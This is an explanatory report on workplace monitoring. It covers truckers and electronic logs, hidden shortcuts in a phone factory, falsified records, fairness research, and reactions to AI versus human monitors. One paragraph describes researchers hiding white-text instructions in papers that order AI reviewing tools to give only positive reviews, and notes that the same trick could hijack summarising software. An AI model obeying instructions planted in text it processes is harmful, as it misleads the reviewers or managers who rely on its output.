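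An industry critic quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* accepts the findings on crashes but disputes the increase in speeding, and sees a decrease in speeding violations instead. The critic says companies often buy the logging device as part of a larger system that also reports each truck's speed to the office, and drivers slow down when the office can see it. Both accounts could be right about different drivers, since a person who owns and drives a single truck has no office watching.

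Even if the mandate did cause drivers to speed, speeding may not be the only reason safety did not improve. According to the University of Arkansas summary, research has found only a limited link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes, and a much stronger one between unsafe driving and fatal crashes. The hours rules might therefore have prevented few crashes even if every driver had followed them and none had sped. The data also end less than nine months after the mandate began, so they do not show whether drivers later adopted safer habits.

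### What factory workers hid from managers

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied workers at a Chinese factory who hid better ways of working. The factory was then the world's second largest producer of mobile phones. Managers could see across production floors several football fields long, hat colours showed everyone's role, and computers reported each line's output in real time.

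Three Chinese-born students took jobs on the assembly lines for a month, and only three senior managers knew they were researchers. The students worked shifts of up to twelve hours, lived in the factory dormitories and used their breaks to record what they had seen. They observed for about 800 hours in total.

Co-workers taught the students two ways to do the job, one for when no one was looking and one for visitors. The official way to label circuit boards was to fit a cover to each board and then add a bar code, one board at a time. Workers had found that they could stick the bar codes onto a tray of covers beforehand, which one student judged to be at least four times faster. Workers also cut the fingertips off their gloves to handle small parts, and the whole line changed into intact gloves when a customer came. One student counted 17 people at 13 stations that officially had one operator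 each. During an important visit, a colleague led the extra workers to a rest area until the visitor left.

The open floor made it easier for workers to hide their faster methods, because they could see managers coming from far away. Junior supervisors and the staff who delivered parts acted as lookouts. When they signaled, everyone switched to the slower official method, and Bernstein observed that output fell while managers were watching.

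Workers used the faster methods mostly to meet their targets without trouble, since they earned a flat rate per shift and made no extra money by working faster. When they followed the official procedure, work piled up and managers complained that they were slow, but they got into trouble if managers caught them using their own methods. Proposing a change officially took time and required data that the workers did not have, and the suggestion boxes on every line stayed empty. One worker said of the result, "Everyone is happy: management sees what they want to see".

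### The curtain experiment

Bernstein returned about ten months later, intending to test whether more visibility would help. Engineers had put up a curtain to separate two lines, and a worker remarked that the workers could be much more productive if curtains went all the way round, so Bernstein tested that instead. About 16 lines, each with a day shift and a night shift, were making almost identical data cards (small devices that connect a laptop to a mobile network). Bernstein randomly chose two lines and surrounded them with curtains for five months, which enclosed four crews and left 28 in the open. The table gives both groups' average output of defect-free units per hour.

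| | Curtained, before | Curtained, after | Open, before | Open, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 216.0 | 240.0 | 219.1 | 218.2 |
| Day shift | 220.1 | 233.1 | 219.2 | 215.4 |
| Night shift | 211.7 | 246.9 | 218.9 | 220.9 |

Output rose by 24 units an hour on the lines behind curtains and fell by about one on the other lines, a difference of about 25 units, or 12%. Bernstein describes the gain as up to 10–15%. Several of the paper's calculations, which follow each line separately, give a gain of only 15 to 17 units, or 7–8%. The most cautious calculation, which averages each line's output before and after the curtains, gives about 21 units, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 40. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence of a real improvement than of its size.

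People sometimes work harder because they know researchers are studying them. Bernstein argues against this explanation for the improvement because the night shift improved more than the day shift, even though it believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing. But the crews swapped between days and nights about once a month, so that belief may not have lasted.

Workers attributed the gain about equally to three changes. They could fix temporary problems themselves, for example by moving people to a station where work was piling up. They could try new methods before having to defend them, and the observers listed 16 that were tried in the first week. They also lost less time to hiding and to visitors who chatted or picked up the products. That last change would have helped even if the workers had no secret methods, so hidden practices can't explain the whole gain.

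The hidden practices helped production because the people who used them knew the work best. An operator who repeats a task 2,400 times a shift will find improvements that an engineer timing the job misses, and a written procedure can't cover every faulty part or broken tool. Workers also had a reason to care about the result, since they had targets to meet and the factory counted only defect-free units. Hidden shortcuts are more dangerous when the harm takes longer to appear. Some workers checked two circuit boards at once, and a fault they missed might not show up until a customer had the phone.

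The curtain hid how people worked, but computers still recorded how much each line produced, and the analysts who read those figures noticed the improvement after about a month. Bernstein's results are therefore evidence against watching every step, but not against measuring output. An AI camera system that compared each hand movement with the written procedure would take away the privacy that these workers used to improve the procedure.

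The experiment involved only two physical lines in one factory. Bernstein also could not take the curtains down to see whether output fell again, because the factory was entering its busiest season and then changed its products.

### Fabricating the record

Workers at the factory also recorded false data. A whiteboard in front of each line was supposed to show how many units the line had made that hour. One of the students noticed a worker writing 240 every hour without looking at the computer's count. The worker explained that managers would come over to complain if the figure missed the target, and that the line always made enough by the end of the day. The workers behind the curtains moved the whiteboard outside, kept writing smooth figures on it for passers-by, and put up screens inside that showed them the real count.

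This did little harm, because the daily totals were correct and managers could look up the true hourly figures. Falsified driving hours are more serious. When Scott and colleagues studied the logging mandate, its supporters regarded the devices as hard to manipulate. By 2026, some providers were selling manipulation as a service. Overdrive's *Electronic Logging Devices* (2026) reports that officials watched a driver call a provider and have the day's hours reset. In November, the regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, announced that it was revoking the registration of 133 devices. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) notes that the agency had never removed so many at once. One of the banned devices was back on the register within a week.

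Inspectors can catch this kind of fraud by checking the log against a record the cheater does not control. In a case described in Overdrive's *ELD-tampering out-of-service orders*, the log showed a driver off duty all day in Arizona, but a fuel receipt showed the driver was more than 1,000 miles away in Missouri at that time. Someone had shifted the log back by at least three days.

Sometimes the employer, rather than the worker being watched, falsifies the record. CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026) reports that drivers at a 200-truck fleet said in sworn statements that the fleet's electronic logging device came with an editing service that routinely gave them extra hours. Other drivers told Overdrive that their companies pressured them into driving up to 22 hours a day. The government uses the log to monitor both the driver and the company, so a company that profits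 from long hours has a reason to falsify it. This leaves drivers with no record to show how long the company made them drive.

Garner-Bunch (2026), in *CVSA study links ELD tampering to nearly 56% higher crash rate*, reports that companies cited for tampering with electronic logging devices crashed much more often than others. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which brings together inspectors and industry, drew the figures from roadside inspections. Tired drivers may have caused some of those crashes, but companies that falsify their logs may also neglect their brakes, so the 56% is not an estimate of the effect of tampering alone.

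These frauds also make the earlier findings on the mandate less certain, because a clean electronic log doesn't prove that the driver complied. If some drivers had already found ways to edit their logs in 2018, part of the drop in hours violations would be a drop in detection. There is no sign that editing was common then, but any measure of compliance that comes from the monitoring device itself could be wrong for this reason.

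Office workers can fabricate activity more easily. Many monitoring programs treat keystrokes and mouse movements as signs of work, so a "mouse jiggler", a cheap gadget or program that moves the cursor every few seconds, can make an unattended computer look busy. Bloomberg reported in June 2024 that the US bank Wells Fargo had dismissed more than a dozen employees in its wealth and investment management business. The bank's disclosures to the industry's regulator cited allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to create an impression of active work.

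The case shows that some employees fake activity and that an employer may treat this as dishonesty serious enough for dismissal, but it does not show how common the practice is. The disclosures also leave unclear whether the employees had neglected their work or had finished it and wanted to avoid looking idle. Their reason matters for judging the monitor. Software that counts keystrokes will record an hour as idle if an analyst spends it reading a long report. Some people may fake activity to stop the software from misclassifying their work, and others to cover for not working.

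### Avoiding the monitor

People can also avoid being monitored. The logging mandate exempts trucks with engines from before 2000, and *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026), from the regulator FMCSA, confirms a similar exemption for older trucks. The University of Arkansas summary suggests that some firms may run old trucks to escape the mandate, even though these trucks use more fuel and are less reliable, but it gives no figures. A company might equally keep an old truck because it cannot afford a new one.

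Workers who avoid difficult tasks can distort comparisons with their colleagues without falsifying anything. Suppose a call-centre agent takes eight easy calls that score 90 and two difficult ones that score 50. The average is 82. If the agent finds reasons to transfer the difficult calls, the average rises to 90, though the agent handles no call any better. The colleague who takes them gets a lower score for doing harder work. Agents gain more from this tactic when an AI monitor scores every conversation than when a supervisor samples a few, because every difficult call counts.

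### Speaking and writing for an AI

AI monitors that interpret speech and text give people something new to adapt to, such as a score for friendliness or engagement. Workers who know that software counts their keystrokes know how to raise the count, but workers scored on these qualities usually have to guess what will raise their scores. They change their behaviour to fit the guess, whether or not it is right.

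*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve experiments with more than 13,000 participants. People who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical, and less intuitive or emotional, than people who expected a human assessor. The researchers trace this to a common belief that AI values analytical qualities most, and the effect weakened when they led participants to question that belief. An employer using such a tool could therefore hire or promote people for qualities they exaggerated for the software. Most participants imagined or took part in a single assessment, though, and people whom an AI monitors every day would have more chance to learn what it actually rewards.

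In July 2025, Nikkei Asia found 17 draft research papers containing hidden instructions to AI tools, such as an order to give only positive reviews. The writers had put the instructions in white text or tiny print, expecting reviewers to paste the papers into an AI system instead of reading them. The same trick could work on software that summarises employees' reports for a manager, if the software follows instructions in the text it is meant to summarise.

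Most workers will probably adapt in ordinary ways. Burger King employees could recite to every customer the phrases that Patty checks for. A script would work less well with software that also judges tone of voice, but employees could learn to put on the right tone too. They might also stop doing helpful things that the software could misread, such as joking with a regular customer or speaking bluntly to someone about to make an expensive mistake.

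### Telling improvement from gaming

A change in behaviour is the intended improvement when the recorded act is what the employer wants or reliably leads to it. A server who stops stealing because the software would detect it has improved, and so has a driver who stops work on time and then drives home at a normal speed. Whether they act out of conviction matters for how they behave after monitoring ends, but the behaviour is just as useful until then.

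The most direct test for gaming is to check the outcome the measure stands for, which for truckers meant looking at crashes as well as hours violations. If the measure improves but the outcome doesn't, that suggests gaming but does not prove it. Drivers might have obeyed the hours rules and still crashed as often if tiredness had caused few of the crashes. The increase in unsafe driving is important to Scott and colleagues' argument because it shows a specific way drivers could have cancelled out the benefit of following the hours rules.

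Outcomes are often rare or slow to appear, so an employer may need a second measure that does not affect anyone's pay or standing. Suppose a call centre starts rewarding agents for their AI politeness scores, while trained listeners separately rate a random sample of calls. Before the reward, a 10-point difference in the AI score between agents went with a 4-point difference in the listeners' ratings. If the AI score then rises by 20 points, the listeners' ratings should rise by about 8. A rise of only 2 would suggest that agents have mostly learned to raise the AI score without becoming more polite. The check works only while the listeners' ratings do not affect rewards, because agents would otherwise adapt to the listeners too.

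Fabricated records tend to be too regular. A production line with faulty parts and tired people does not make exactly 240 units hour after hour, and real typing comes in uneven bursts. But unusual patterns can have innocent causes, such as a disability that makes someone type differently, so they justify looking for other evidence but are not enough to accuse anyone.

The factory shows why an employer should also find out what rule-breaking achieves before stopping it. If managers had seen the pre-labelled covers on camera, they would have recorded a violation, and enforcing the rule would have slowed production. The workers freely explained their methods to new colleagues and, once they trusted the researchers, described the methods to them in detail. Senior managers were surprised when they later heard what workers had said about their ideas, because the company was constantly looking for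 such improvements.

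## What makes monitoring seem fair or unfair to the people watched?

On average, monitored workers rate their treatment about as fair as unmonitored workers do. Ravid and colleagues pooled ten samples in their 2020 draft and found a correlation of −.04 between monitoring and perceived fairness, with an interval from −.16 to .09. The credibility interval was much wider, from −.25 to .18, so monitoring seems to make work feel less fair in some settings and fairer in others. Monitored workers were more likely to feel that their privacy had suffered (a correlation of .34, from four samples). People can apparently find monitoring intrusive without finding it unfair. Much depends on how the employer monitors them.

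### Procedures, outcomes, explanations and respect

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how someone makes a decision. The idea comes from John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's 1975 research on legal disputes, which linked a sense of fairness to having some control over the process or a say in it. Gerald Leventhal added in 1980 that a fair procedure is consistent, unbiased, accurate, open to correction, ethical and representative of the people it affects. When software flags a call-centre agent for a long silence, the agent will probably think the procedure fairer if they can explain that the customer was looking for a bill and the manager then deletes the flag.

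People also judge whether the outcome is fair, which researchers call distributive justice. A warehouse picker who lifts heavy boxes all day may resent getting the same bonus as a colleague who scans the same number of items an hour but handles paperbacks.

Explanations also affect whether monitoring seems fair. A driver is likely to react better if a manager explains that the cab camera saves footage only after hard braking, and the driver can watch that footage, than if the driver discovers the camera halfway through a shift.

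Monitoring can be disrespectful, even humiliating, when the employer has explained it fully. *Watched but Not Seen* (Jansen, Noorda and colleagues, 2026) describes webcams that the call-centre company Teleperformance uses to check on people working from home. If someone leaves the desk or picks up a phone, the system takes a photograph and sends it to the manager. In the paper's survey of 3,089 employees in the Netherlands, people monitored more heavily by devices felt less recognised at work, but there was no such association for monitoring by supervisors or colleagues. Jansen and colleagues suggest that workers may conclude their manager doesn't think they are worth the time. The survey can't show which came first, since employers may use more devices in jobs where people already feel less recognised.

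### Which design features change reactions

Ravid and colleagues also pooled studies in which everyone was monitored, but the monitoring was more transparent or less invasive for some people than for others. The table gives the correlations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| More of this feature | Perceived fairness | Sense of invaded privacy | Work attitudes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
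| Transparency | .22 (.04 to .41) | −.08 (−.20 to .03) | .24 (.10 to .39) |
| Workers' control over monitoring | .26 (.11 to .41) | −.15 (−.27 to −.03) | .24 (.12 to .36) |
| Invasiveness | −.16 (−.29 to −.02) | .17 (.02 to .32) | −.17 (−.25 to −.08) |

Workers' control over how and when monitoring happens correlates most strongly with how fair they rate it. In about 65 of 100 random pairs of workers, the one with more control gives the higher fairness rating. The invasiveness figures include studies of control, so the second and third rows overlap.

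More transparent monitoring also went with higher job satisfaction (.38) and feeling more supported by the employer (.37). It had little relationship with privacy, perhaps because people who know about a camera are still being watched. The relationship with fairness varied a lot between settings, with a credibility interval from −.08 to .53.

Tracking more things about each person was almost unrelated to perceived fairness (−.04) but was associated with a weaker sense of autonomy (−.24). More invasive monitoring was also associated with worse performance (−.22), though this estimate comes from six samples and its interval nearly reaches zero. Employers may therefore be able to collect less data without hurting performance.

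The reason an employer gives for monitoring also matters. Compared with no monitoring, monitoring to appraise performance or prevent losses correlated −.20 with work attitudes, and monitoring for safety or record-keeping correlated .05. The correlation was −.27 for monitoring without a stated reason and .20 for monitoring for employee development. This order is what one would expect, but the averages for the two extremes each came from only three samples and had intervals that included zero.

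Employers can also change the purpose of a system after stating it. Temple University's *From worker empowerment to managerial control* describes a case study of a Chinese firm that introduced AI to support its salespeople, then gradually began using it for surveillance and to replace workers. Salespeople who accepted the tool for its original purpose would have had good reason to feel cheated.

### Stress, targets and feedback

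It is much less certain that better design reduces stress. Ravid and colleagues found a correlation of .15 between stress and monitoring for appraisal or loss prevention, .16 for safety and record-keeping, and .19 where the employer gave no reason. Correlations were also similar whether monitoring was continuous or occasional, and whether it tracked the task or the person. They conclude that monitoring increases stress whatever its characteristics.

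That goes somewhat beyond the data. No study of developmental monitoring had measured stress, and only two studies had examined transparency and stress, too few to pool. Employers are often told to make monitoring developmental and transparent, and these are among the most common recommendations. So far there is no good evidence that either change reduces stress, but their effects on stress have hardly been tested.

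Performance targets and feedback seem to make reactions to monitoring worse. In their 2022 meta-analysis, Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring correlated −.25 with job satisfaction when people had targets and −.08 when they did not. When people received feedback, monitoring correlated −.31 with satisfaction and .27 with stress. Without feedback, the correlations were −.10 and −.02.

The feedback result is surprising because managers are usually told that feedback helps. The study settings may partly explain it. All 11 stress samples without feedback came from laboratories, and laboratory studies overall found no average relationship between monitoring and stress. Three of the four samples with feedback came from real workplaces, so the comparison mixes the effect of feedback with the difference between an hour in a laboratory and a job. The satisfaction figure for targets comes from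 only two samples totaling 120 people, and Siegel and colleagues call all these comparisons tentative.

### Why monitored people cheated more

Monitoring gives people a reason to follow the rules, because someone may catch them if they don't. In *Stripped of agency*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) argue that it can also weaken another reason, people's sense that they are responsible for their own conduct. The same team describes its studies to managers in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022).

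The first study was a survey of more than 100 employees across the United States, some of whom were monitored at work. The monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. The team then ran an experiment to test whether monitoring caused any of this behavior.

Researchers gave another 200 US employees several tasks and told half of them beforehand that they would be monitored electronically. Everyone then had a chance to cheat, and the participants who believed they were being monitored were more likely to do it. Because the researchers chose whom to tell, the result can't be explained by employers watching dishonest people more closely.

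Thiel and colleagues explain it through moral disengagement, a theory about how people come to act against their own standards without feeling guilty. One way is to treat the act as someone else's responsibility. Monitored participants were more likely than unmonitored ones to say that the authority in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour, and less likely to take responsibility themselves. If a camera is watching, a cashier who normally hands back extra change because it is honest might start to see honesty as the camera operator's responsibility.

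Thiel and colleagues found that monitored people were less likely to cheat when they felt fairly treated. They varied how respectfully the administrator dealt with participants and whether participants received the cash reward they had been promised. They link the result to participants' sense of responsibility, which monitoring weakened less when people felt fairly treated, though they expect monitoring always to weaken it a little.

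The evidence that monitoring caused the cheating is stronger than the evidence that it did so by weakening people's sense of responsibility. The team measured that sense but did not alter it independently, and people who cheat may look for someone else to blame. Workers might also cheat to get back at an employer that distrusts them. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* favours this explanation. In that field experiment, monitoring made workers much less punctual, with or without harsh incentives, but made no difference to how many stole (about 10%).

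Fair treatment should weaken both motives, so its effects don't show which one caused the behaviour. A better test would look at who gets hurt. Someone taking revenge on an employer has no reason to cheat a customer or a colleague, while someone who no longer feels responsible might cheat either. Jolly, Dunlop and colleagues (2025) lend some support to Thiel's account in *It's not my responsibility*, reporting that working with algorithms that restrict people's autonomy encourages them to behave unethically and to shift responsibility onto others.

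The restaurant software described earlier, which reduced theft, identified a particular kind of theft and gave the manager the server's name. That result is consistent with the view of Thiel and colleagues, who accept that monitoring can deter specific misconduct when a response quickly follows. Their warning applies more to broad surveillance of jobs in which employers still depend on people's consciences for everything the system can't check.

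### Does a say in decisions help?

Thiel and colleagues advise employers to let workers help decide what is off-limits. Siegel, König and Jörg (2025), in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, looked for benefits of worker participation by surveying 391 workers at 29 industrial organisations in south-west Germany. The workers ticked which of 15 monitoring techniques their company used, such as recording how fast they worked, and answered questions about stress, satisfaction and engagement.

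Average stress was higher at companies where workers reported more monitoring techniques, by 0.10 points on a five-point scale for each extra technique. Satisfaction and engagement had no clear relationship with the amount of monitoring.

The researchers expected three things to soften the effects of monitoring: a supervisor who consults the team, an influential works council (in Germany, an elected employee body with a legal say over new monitoring systems), and a belief that the data help workers develop. None did so reliably. In companies where workers saw more developmental benefit, monitoring was more negatively related to satisfaction. Among workers in the same company, this belief had a very small effect on engagement in the expected direction.

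Within companies, workers whose supervisors consulted them were still much more satisfied (a correlation of .56), and workers who thought the data put them under pressure were more stressed (.40). But being consulted did not make each additional monitoring technique any less stressful.

The study is a weak test of whether workers should help design a monitoring system, because it measured whether supervisors listened to ideas in general. A worker could have a very open supervisor but no influence over a system that head office had bought. Siegel, König and Jörg cite two laboratory experiments in which participation in monitoring reduced bad reactions, though they doubt that those results transfer to large organisations. They didn't measure fairness judgements, so their results don't contradict the correlation of .26 between control and fairness. German law already limits what employers may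 do with the data, so a good supervisor or a reassuring purpose may make less difference there.

### When the manager can see the data

*Who's watching you?* (Wolff, Niessen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it matters whether a monitor reports to a manager. In the study, 886 employees reacted to a scenario about software that monitors work behaviour. In some versions only the employee could see and use the data, and in others the manager could.

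When the leader had access, people felt more anxious about being evaluated, saw a greater invasion of privacy, expected more frustration of their basic psychological needs and were less willing to accept the software. Wolff and colleagues also varied whether the software greatly reduced the employee's workload, whether the employee got on well with the leader, whether the leader cared more about tasks or relationships, and whether a works council supported the system. The last three, the social features, did not soften people's reactions as the researchers had expected, even when the software was useful.

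People who strongly believed that data in companies should be transparent minded the leader's access less. They brought this attitude with them, and an employer can't produce it by publishing a policy. It also differs from transparency in the meta-analysis, which meant how much workers knew about the monitoring.

People imagining a manager who reads their data may overestimate how much they would care after a year, or underestimate it because they can't lose a bonus in a scenario. The design also changed who could see the data at the same time as who could use them, so either change could have caused the bad reactions. A manager who can see scores but can't discipline anyone over them might cause less anxiety.

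Still, as in the German survey, good relations with the boss did little to offset a feature of the monitoring itself. For AI systems that report to supervisors, this suggests that changing who gets the report would do more than improving how managers introduce the system. For example, a system could send safety alerts only to the driver at first, and to a manager only if the same problem kept coming back. Wolff and colleagues did not test such an arrangement, and it would not work for dangers that need an immediate response.

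### Monitoring as protection for workers

Workers can also gain from a record. Siegel and colleagues list fair performance evaluation among the advantages that supporters of monitoring claim. A supervisor working from memory may overrate friends and forget who took the worst shifts, and a log makes both harder. In BRINK News' *Are You Happy to Be Electronically Monitored by Your Company?*, Thiel suggests that monitoring may sometimes make work fairer by replacing ambiguity with something more concrete, but has not tested this.

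Two studies offer some indirect evidence. In the restaurant study, servers with no recorded theft got more hours after the restaurants adopted the software. In *Effects of Transparent Performance Data on Employee Performance*, a field experiment, the group that received the data cut its strictly nonproductive time by 11% relative to a control group. Employees who had found their supervisors less supportive improved more, perhaps because the data gave them something their supervisors hadn't. But the experiment measured how employees used their time, so it can't show that they were treated more fairly or felt that they were.

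A record can also protect the worker, such as when a recording disproves a customer's complaint that an agent swore. Siegel, König and Jörg point out that workers may welcome a time clock if it gets their overtime credited. The truck drivers whose companies edited their electronic logs lost this kind of protection.

Recordings protect workers only if workers can retrieve them when needed. A call-center agent who needs a manager's permission to retrieve a call has no protection against that manager, and recordings that the company deletes after a week can't clear anyone of a complaint that arrives after a month.

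Records don't get rid of favouritism either if a supervisor chooses whose to read. Suppose two clerks each make ten mistakes a month. If the supervisor checks 80% of one clerk's work and 20% of the other's, she will find about eight mistakes by the first and two by the second. Comparing those totals would be unfair, even though every recorded mistake is real. Checking everyone's work at the same rate would fix this, and an AI monitor can do that at little expense, provided that it makes errors equally often for everyone.

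Monitoring can also seem unfair to workers who benefit from their managers' discretion. Korn Ferry's *Eyes On You* describes the work of Michel Anteby, who studied factories where managers overlooked minor rule-breaking by skilled workers. The workers took this leniency as a sign of respect for their experience. It also gave managers more control over them, since people don't want to lose a privilege. A complete record of what workers do would make the leniency harder to keep up, which would be fairer to everyone else but would feel like an insult to the skilled workers.

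The argument that monitoring protects workers is strongest when people disagree about a plain fact, such as when a shift ended or what someone said, and the worker can obtain the evidence. It is much weaker when software scores qualities such as friendliness, because scoring them requires judgement and the scores may be biased, just as a supervisor's opinion may be.

### Perceived fairness and actual fairness

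Almost all of this research measures whether people think monitoring is fair, and people can mistake an unfair system for a fair one or the reverse. Suppose two call-centre agents each say "thank you" 100 times, but the software recognises 95 from one agent and only 80 from the other because of an accent. If the bonus requires 90, the second agent loses it despite being just as polite. Both agents may still think the system is fair if each sees only their own score and a friendly manager has explained how it works. On the other hand, a perfectly accurate time clock could cause an uproar if the company installed it overnight without telling anyone.

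In Thiel and colleagues' experiment, courtesy and receiving the money they were owed made monitored participants feel fairly treated. An employer could provide both while running a monitoring system full of errors. Thiel and colleagues also cite a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised acceptance by about 70%. Workers who accept a system after such an explanation may still not know how often it is wrong.

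Knowing more about monitoring can also make people less favourable to it. In the German survey, workers at companies with more influential works councils saw less developmental benefit in monitoring. Siegel, König and Jörg suggest that the councils may give a more realistic picture of new technology than management does. If so, people would approve of monitoring partly because they had heard little about its drawbacks, and an employer would be wrong to treat low approval as a communication problem.

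Perceived fairness influences how people behave, including whether they cheat, and the system's actual errors affect who loses a bonus or a job. An employer can learn about perceptions by asking workers. To find out whether the system is actually fair, the employer needs someone to compare its output with independent evidence, such as a sample of calls scored by trained listeners, and check whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others. A staff survey would not reveal the problem with the "thank you" count, because the agent with the accent can't know what the software missed.

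## Do people react differently to an AI monitor than to a human one?

People seem to prefer software to a human observer when nobody else will see the data, but they seem to prefer a human when the observer will judge them. Two sets of experiments that appear to contradict each other mostly fit this pattern, though one result doesn't. Unlike studies that compare monitored people with unmonitored ones, these experiments monitored everyone and varied whether the observer was a human or software.

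### Experiments in which people preferred software

Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, proposed that people dislike tracking partly because they worry about what the person reading the data will think of them. If so, tracking should feel less controlling when no person is involved, because software has no opinion of anyone. They tested this in five experiments with 3,499 people in total.

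In the first, 117 students read about an app that would track them during an aptitude test, recording how long they spent on each question and how often they left the test to browse the internet. In one version an algorithm analysed the data, and in the other an analyst at the company did. The researchers told them that both versions improved performance by 65%, so that neither would seem more effective. About 79% of the students chose the algorithm. They rated their willingness to use it at 5.10 on a seven-point scale, against 3.81 for the analyst.

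The students came to the laboratory later that week, took a test and received feedback by text message. Some believed an algorithm alone was tracking them, while others believed a person was overseeing the algorithm. Afterwards, 17% of the first group wrote about feeling judged, compared with 36% of the second. Only 91 students wrote comments, so this difference is less certain than the preference for the algorithm.

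In the second experiment, 215 MBA students compared two job offers. Both companies required a badge that measured how long employees sat at their desks and how much they talked in meetings. An algorithm analysed the data at one company, and a human resources analyst did at the other. The students said they were more likely to take the job with the algorithm (3.54 out of 7, against 2.66), where they expected to worry less about other people's opinions and to feel freer.

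Each participant in the other experiments read about only one arrangement. Employed adults who imagined a badge that sent its data to an algorithm rated its acceptability at 3.10, and those who imagined an analyst reading the data rated it at 2.70. For a smartwatch in an airline call centre, the figures were 3.81 and 3.30. These gaps of 0.4 and 0.5 points are smaller than the 1.3 and 0.9 in the first two experiments, where students saw both versions side by side. Few workers get to make that comparison, so the smaller gaps are probably a better guide to how workers would react.

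People preferred being tracked by an algorithm to being tracked by a person, but they liked having no monitoring much more. In the fourth experiment, 82% of people who imagined working for a company with no monitoring liked the situation, compared with 47% of those who imagined an algorithm tracking them and about 41% of those who imagined a person tracking them.

### Experiments in which people resisted software

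In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) expected people to feel less autonomy when monitored by an algorithm than by a person. They reasoned that people count on a human observer to understand their intentions and make allowances, but expect software to miss the circumstances, so they have to behave in ways it can't misread. The paper quotes a student who tried to sit like a mannequin during exams because monitoring software might misinterpret her movements.

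Schlund and Zitek first asked 107 people to recall a time when AI had monitored and evaluated them and a time when a person had. People remembered feeling less autonomous with the AI (2.81 on a seven-point scale, against 3.32 with the person) and having a stronger desire to resist, for instance by avoiding or gaming the monitoring (3.54 against 2.93). But the two occasions may have differed in other ways. For example, someone could have compared software that watched for cheating with a friendly boss who sat in on a meeting.

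In the second study, 157 students worked in groups on Zoom video calls to think of themes for an amusement park. The researchers told them that either a research assistant or an AI was following their work. The "AI" was a Zoom account the researchers had set up under the name "AI Technology Feed". After exactly three minutes, the assistant or the account told each group that it wasn't coming up with enough ideas.

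Each student then had five minutes alone to invent attractions for the park. Those with the supposed AI produced 6.1 on average, and those with the assistant 8.4. When the researchers invited comments on the study, 31% of the AI group criticised the surveillance, compared with 7% of the other group.

The human assistant had spoken to the students and then left the call, whereas the AI account had stayed and sent text, so the students may have been reacting to those differences. In a third study, with 117 participants, both the human and the AI stayed throughout, showed no video and sent the message in writing. The AI group still came up with fewer ideas (6.2 against 7.7, or 0.43 standard deviations) and felt much less autonomous (3.91 against 4.61, or 0.70 standard deviations). Seven people in the AI group (12%) criticised the surveillance, compared with none in the human group.

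The gap of 0.43 is large compared with the near-zero average effect of monitoring on performance, but its 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.80. The reason is also unclear. Participants who felt less autonomous did not produce fewer ideas, so the AI group may not have held back in protest. Schlund and Zitek suggest people may have felt uneasy or had trouble concentrating.

### Who sees the data

The two teams meant different things by human monitoring. In the experiments by Raveendhran and Fast, technology collected the data in every monitored condition, and the human version added an analyst who read the data. In the Zoom studies, a person replaced the AI as the observer. Someone could consistently want nobody to look at their data but prefer a human to an AI if they had to be judged.

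The tracking that people preferred also had no overseer. The badge reported directly to the employee, and in two of the experiments the description said that no humans would view the data. An AI system that reports to a manager lacks that privacy. People also reacted somewhat worse when the analyst reading the data worked for their own company rather than for the company that made the badges. Among those who disliked the situation, the intention to quit averaged 3.96 out of 7 with the algorithm, 4.29 with an analyst at the badge company and 4.63 with an analyst in their own company's human resources team. The difference between the two analysts could be due to chance, but its direction fits the scenario study in which people objected more when their manager could see the data.

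### Judgement or feedback

In their fourth study, Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine selling products by telephone for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. Either an algorithm or a person did the analysis, to either evaluate employees or give them developmental feedback. People expected to feel less autonomous under the algorithm than under a person when the purpose was evaluation, but not when it was development.

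Intentions to quit followed the same pattern, but more weakly. When the monitoring was for evaluation, they averaged 5.20 out of 7 with the algorithm and 4.92 with a person, a gap that could be due to chance. When it was for development, they averaged 4.34 with the algorithm and 4.55 with a person.

Raveendhran and Fast had also varied the purpose of the data in their badge experiment with 1,101 employed adults. Some participants read that the company would use the data for business and personnel decisions, and others read that it would use them only for feedback. The table compares the two experiments. Differences are in standard deviations, and positive values favour the algorithm.

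| Experiment and measure | Purpose | Algorithm | Person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlund and Zitek, autonomy | Evaluation | 2.49 | 2.85 | −0.30 |
| Schlund and Zitek, autonomy | Development | 3.18 | 3.03 | +0.13 |
| Raveendhran and Fast, acceptance | Decisions | 2.91 | 2.59 | +0.18 |
| Raveendhran and Fast, acceptance | Feedback only | 3.28 | 2.81 | +0.26 |

In the third row, people accepted the algorithm more readily even when the company would use its data to make decisions about them. Purpose therefore doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because it would predict a negative value there. The wording may be partly responsible. Participants first read that no humans viewed the data and that the badge would send them suggestions for improvement, and only then read a note about personnel decisions, so some of them may not have pictured a machine deciding whether to promote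 them.

Different measures are a less likely explanation, because Schlund and Zitek adapted their autonomy questions from the earlier paper, in which MBA students expected more autonomy with the algorithm.

A study in *MIS Quarterly* found that workers push back when bots have authority over them, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2026). Jason Thatcher, one of the study's researchers, says many people are uncomfortable with the idea of a bot evaluating their work.

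### Imagining monitoring and undergoing it

The Zoom studies found resistance, while most of the badge scenarios did not. This may be because people who only imagine an AI monitor picture something neutral and discreet, then change their minds when it interrupts them. Two results don't fit that explanation. The call-centre study found a penalty for AI even though its participants only imagined being monitored, and students who took an aptitude test in the laboratory complained less about judgement when they thought only an algorithm was tracking them.

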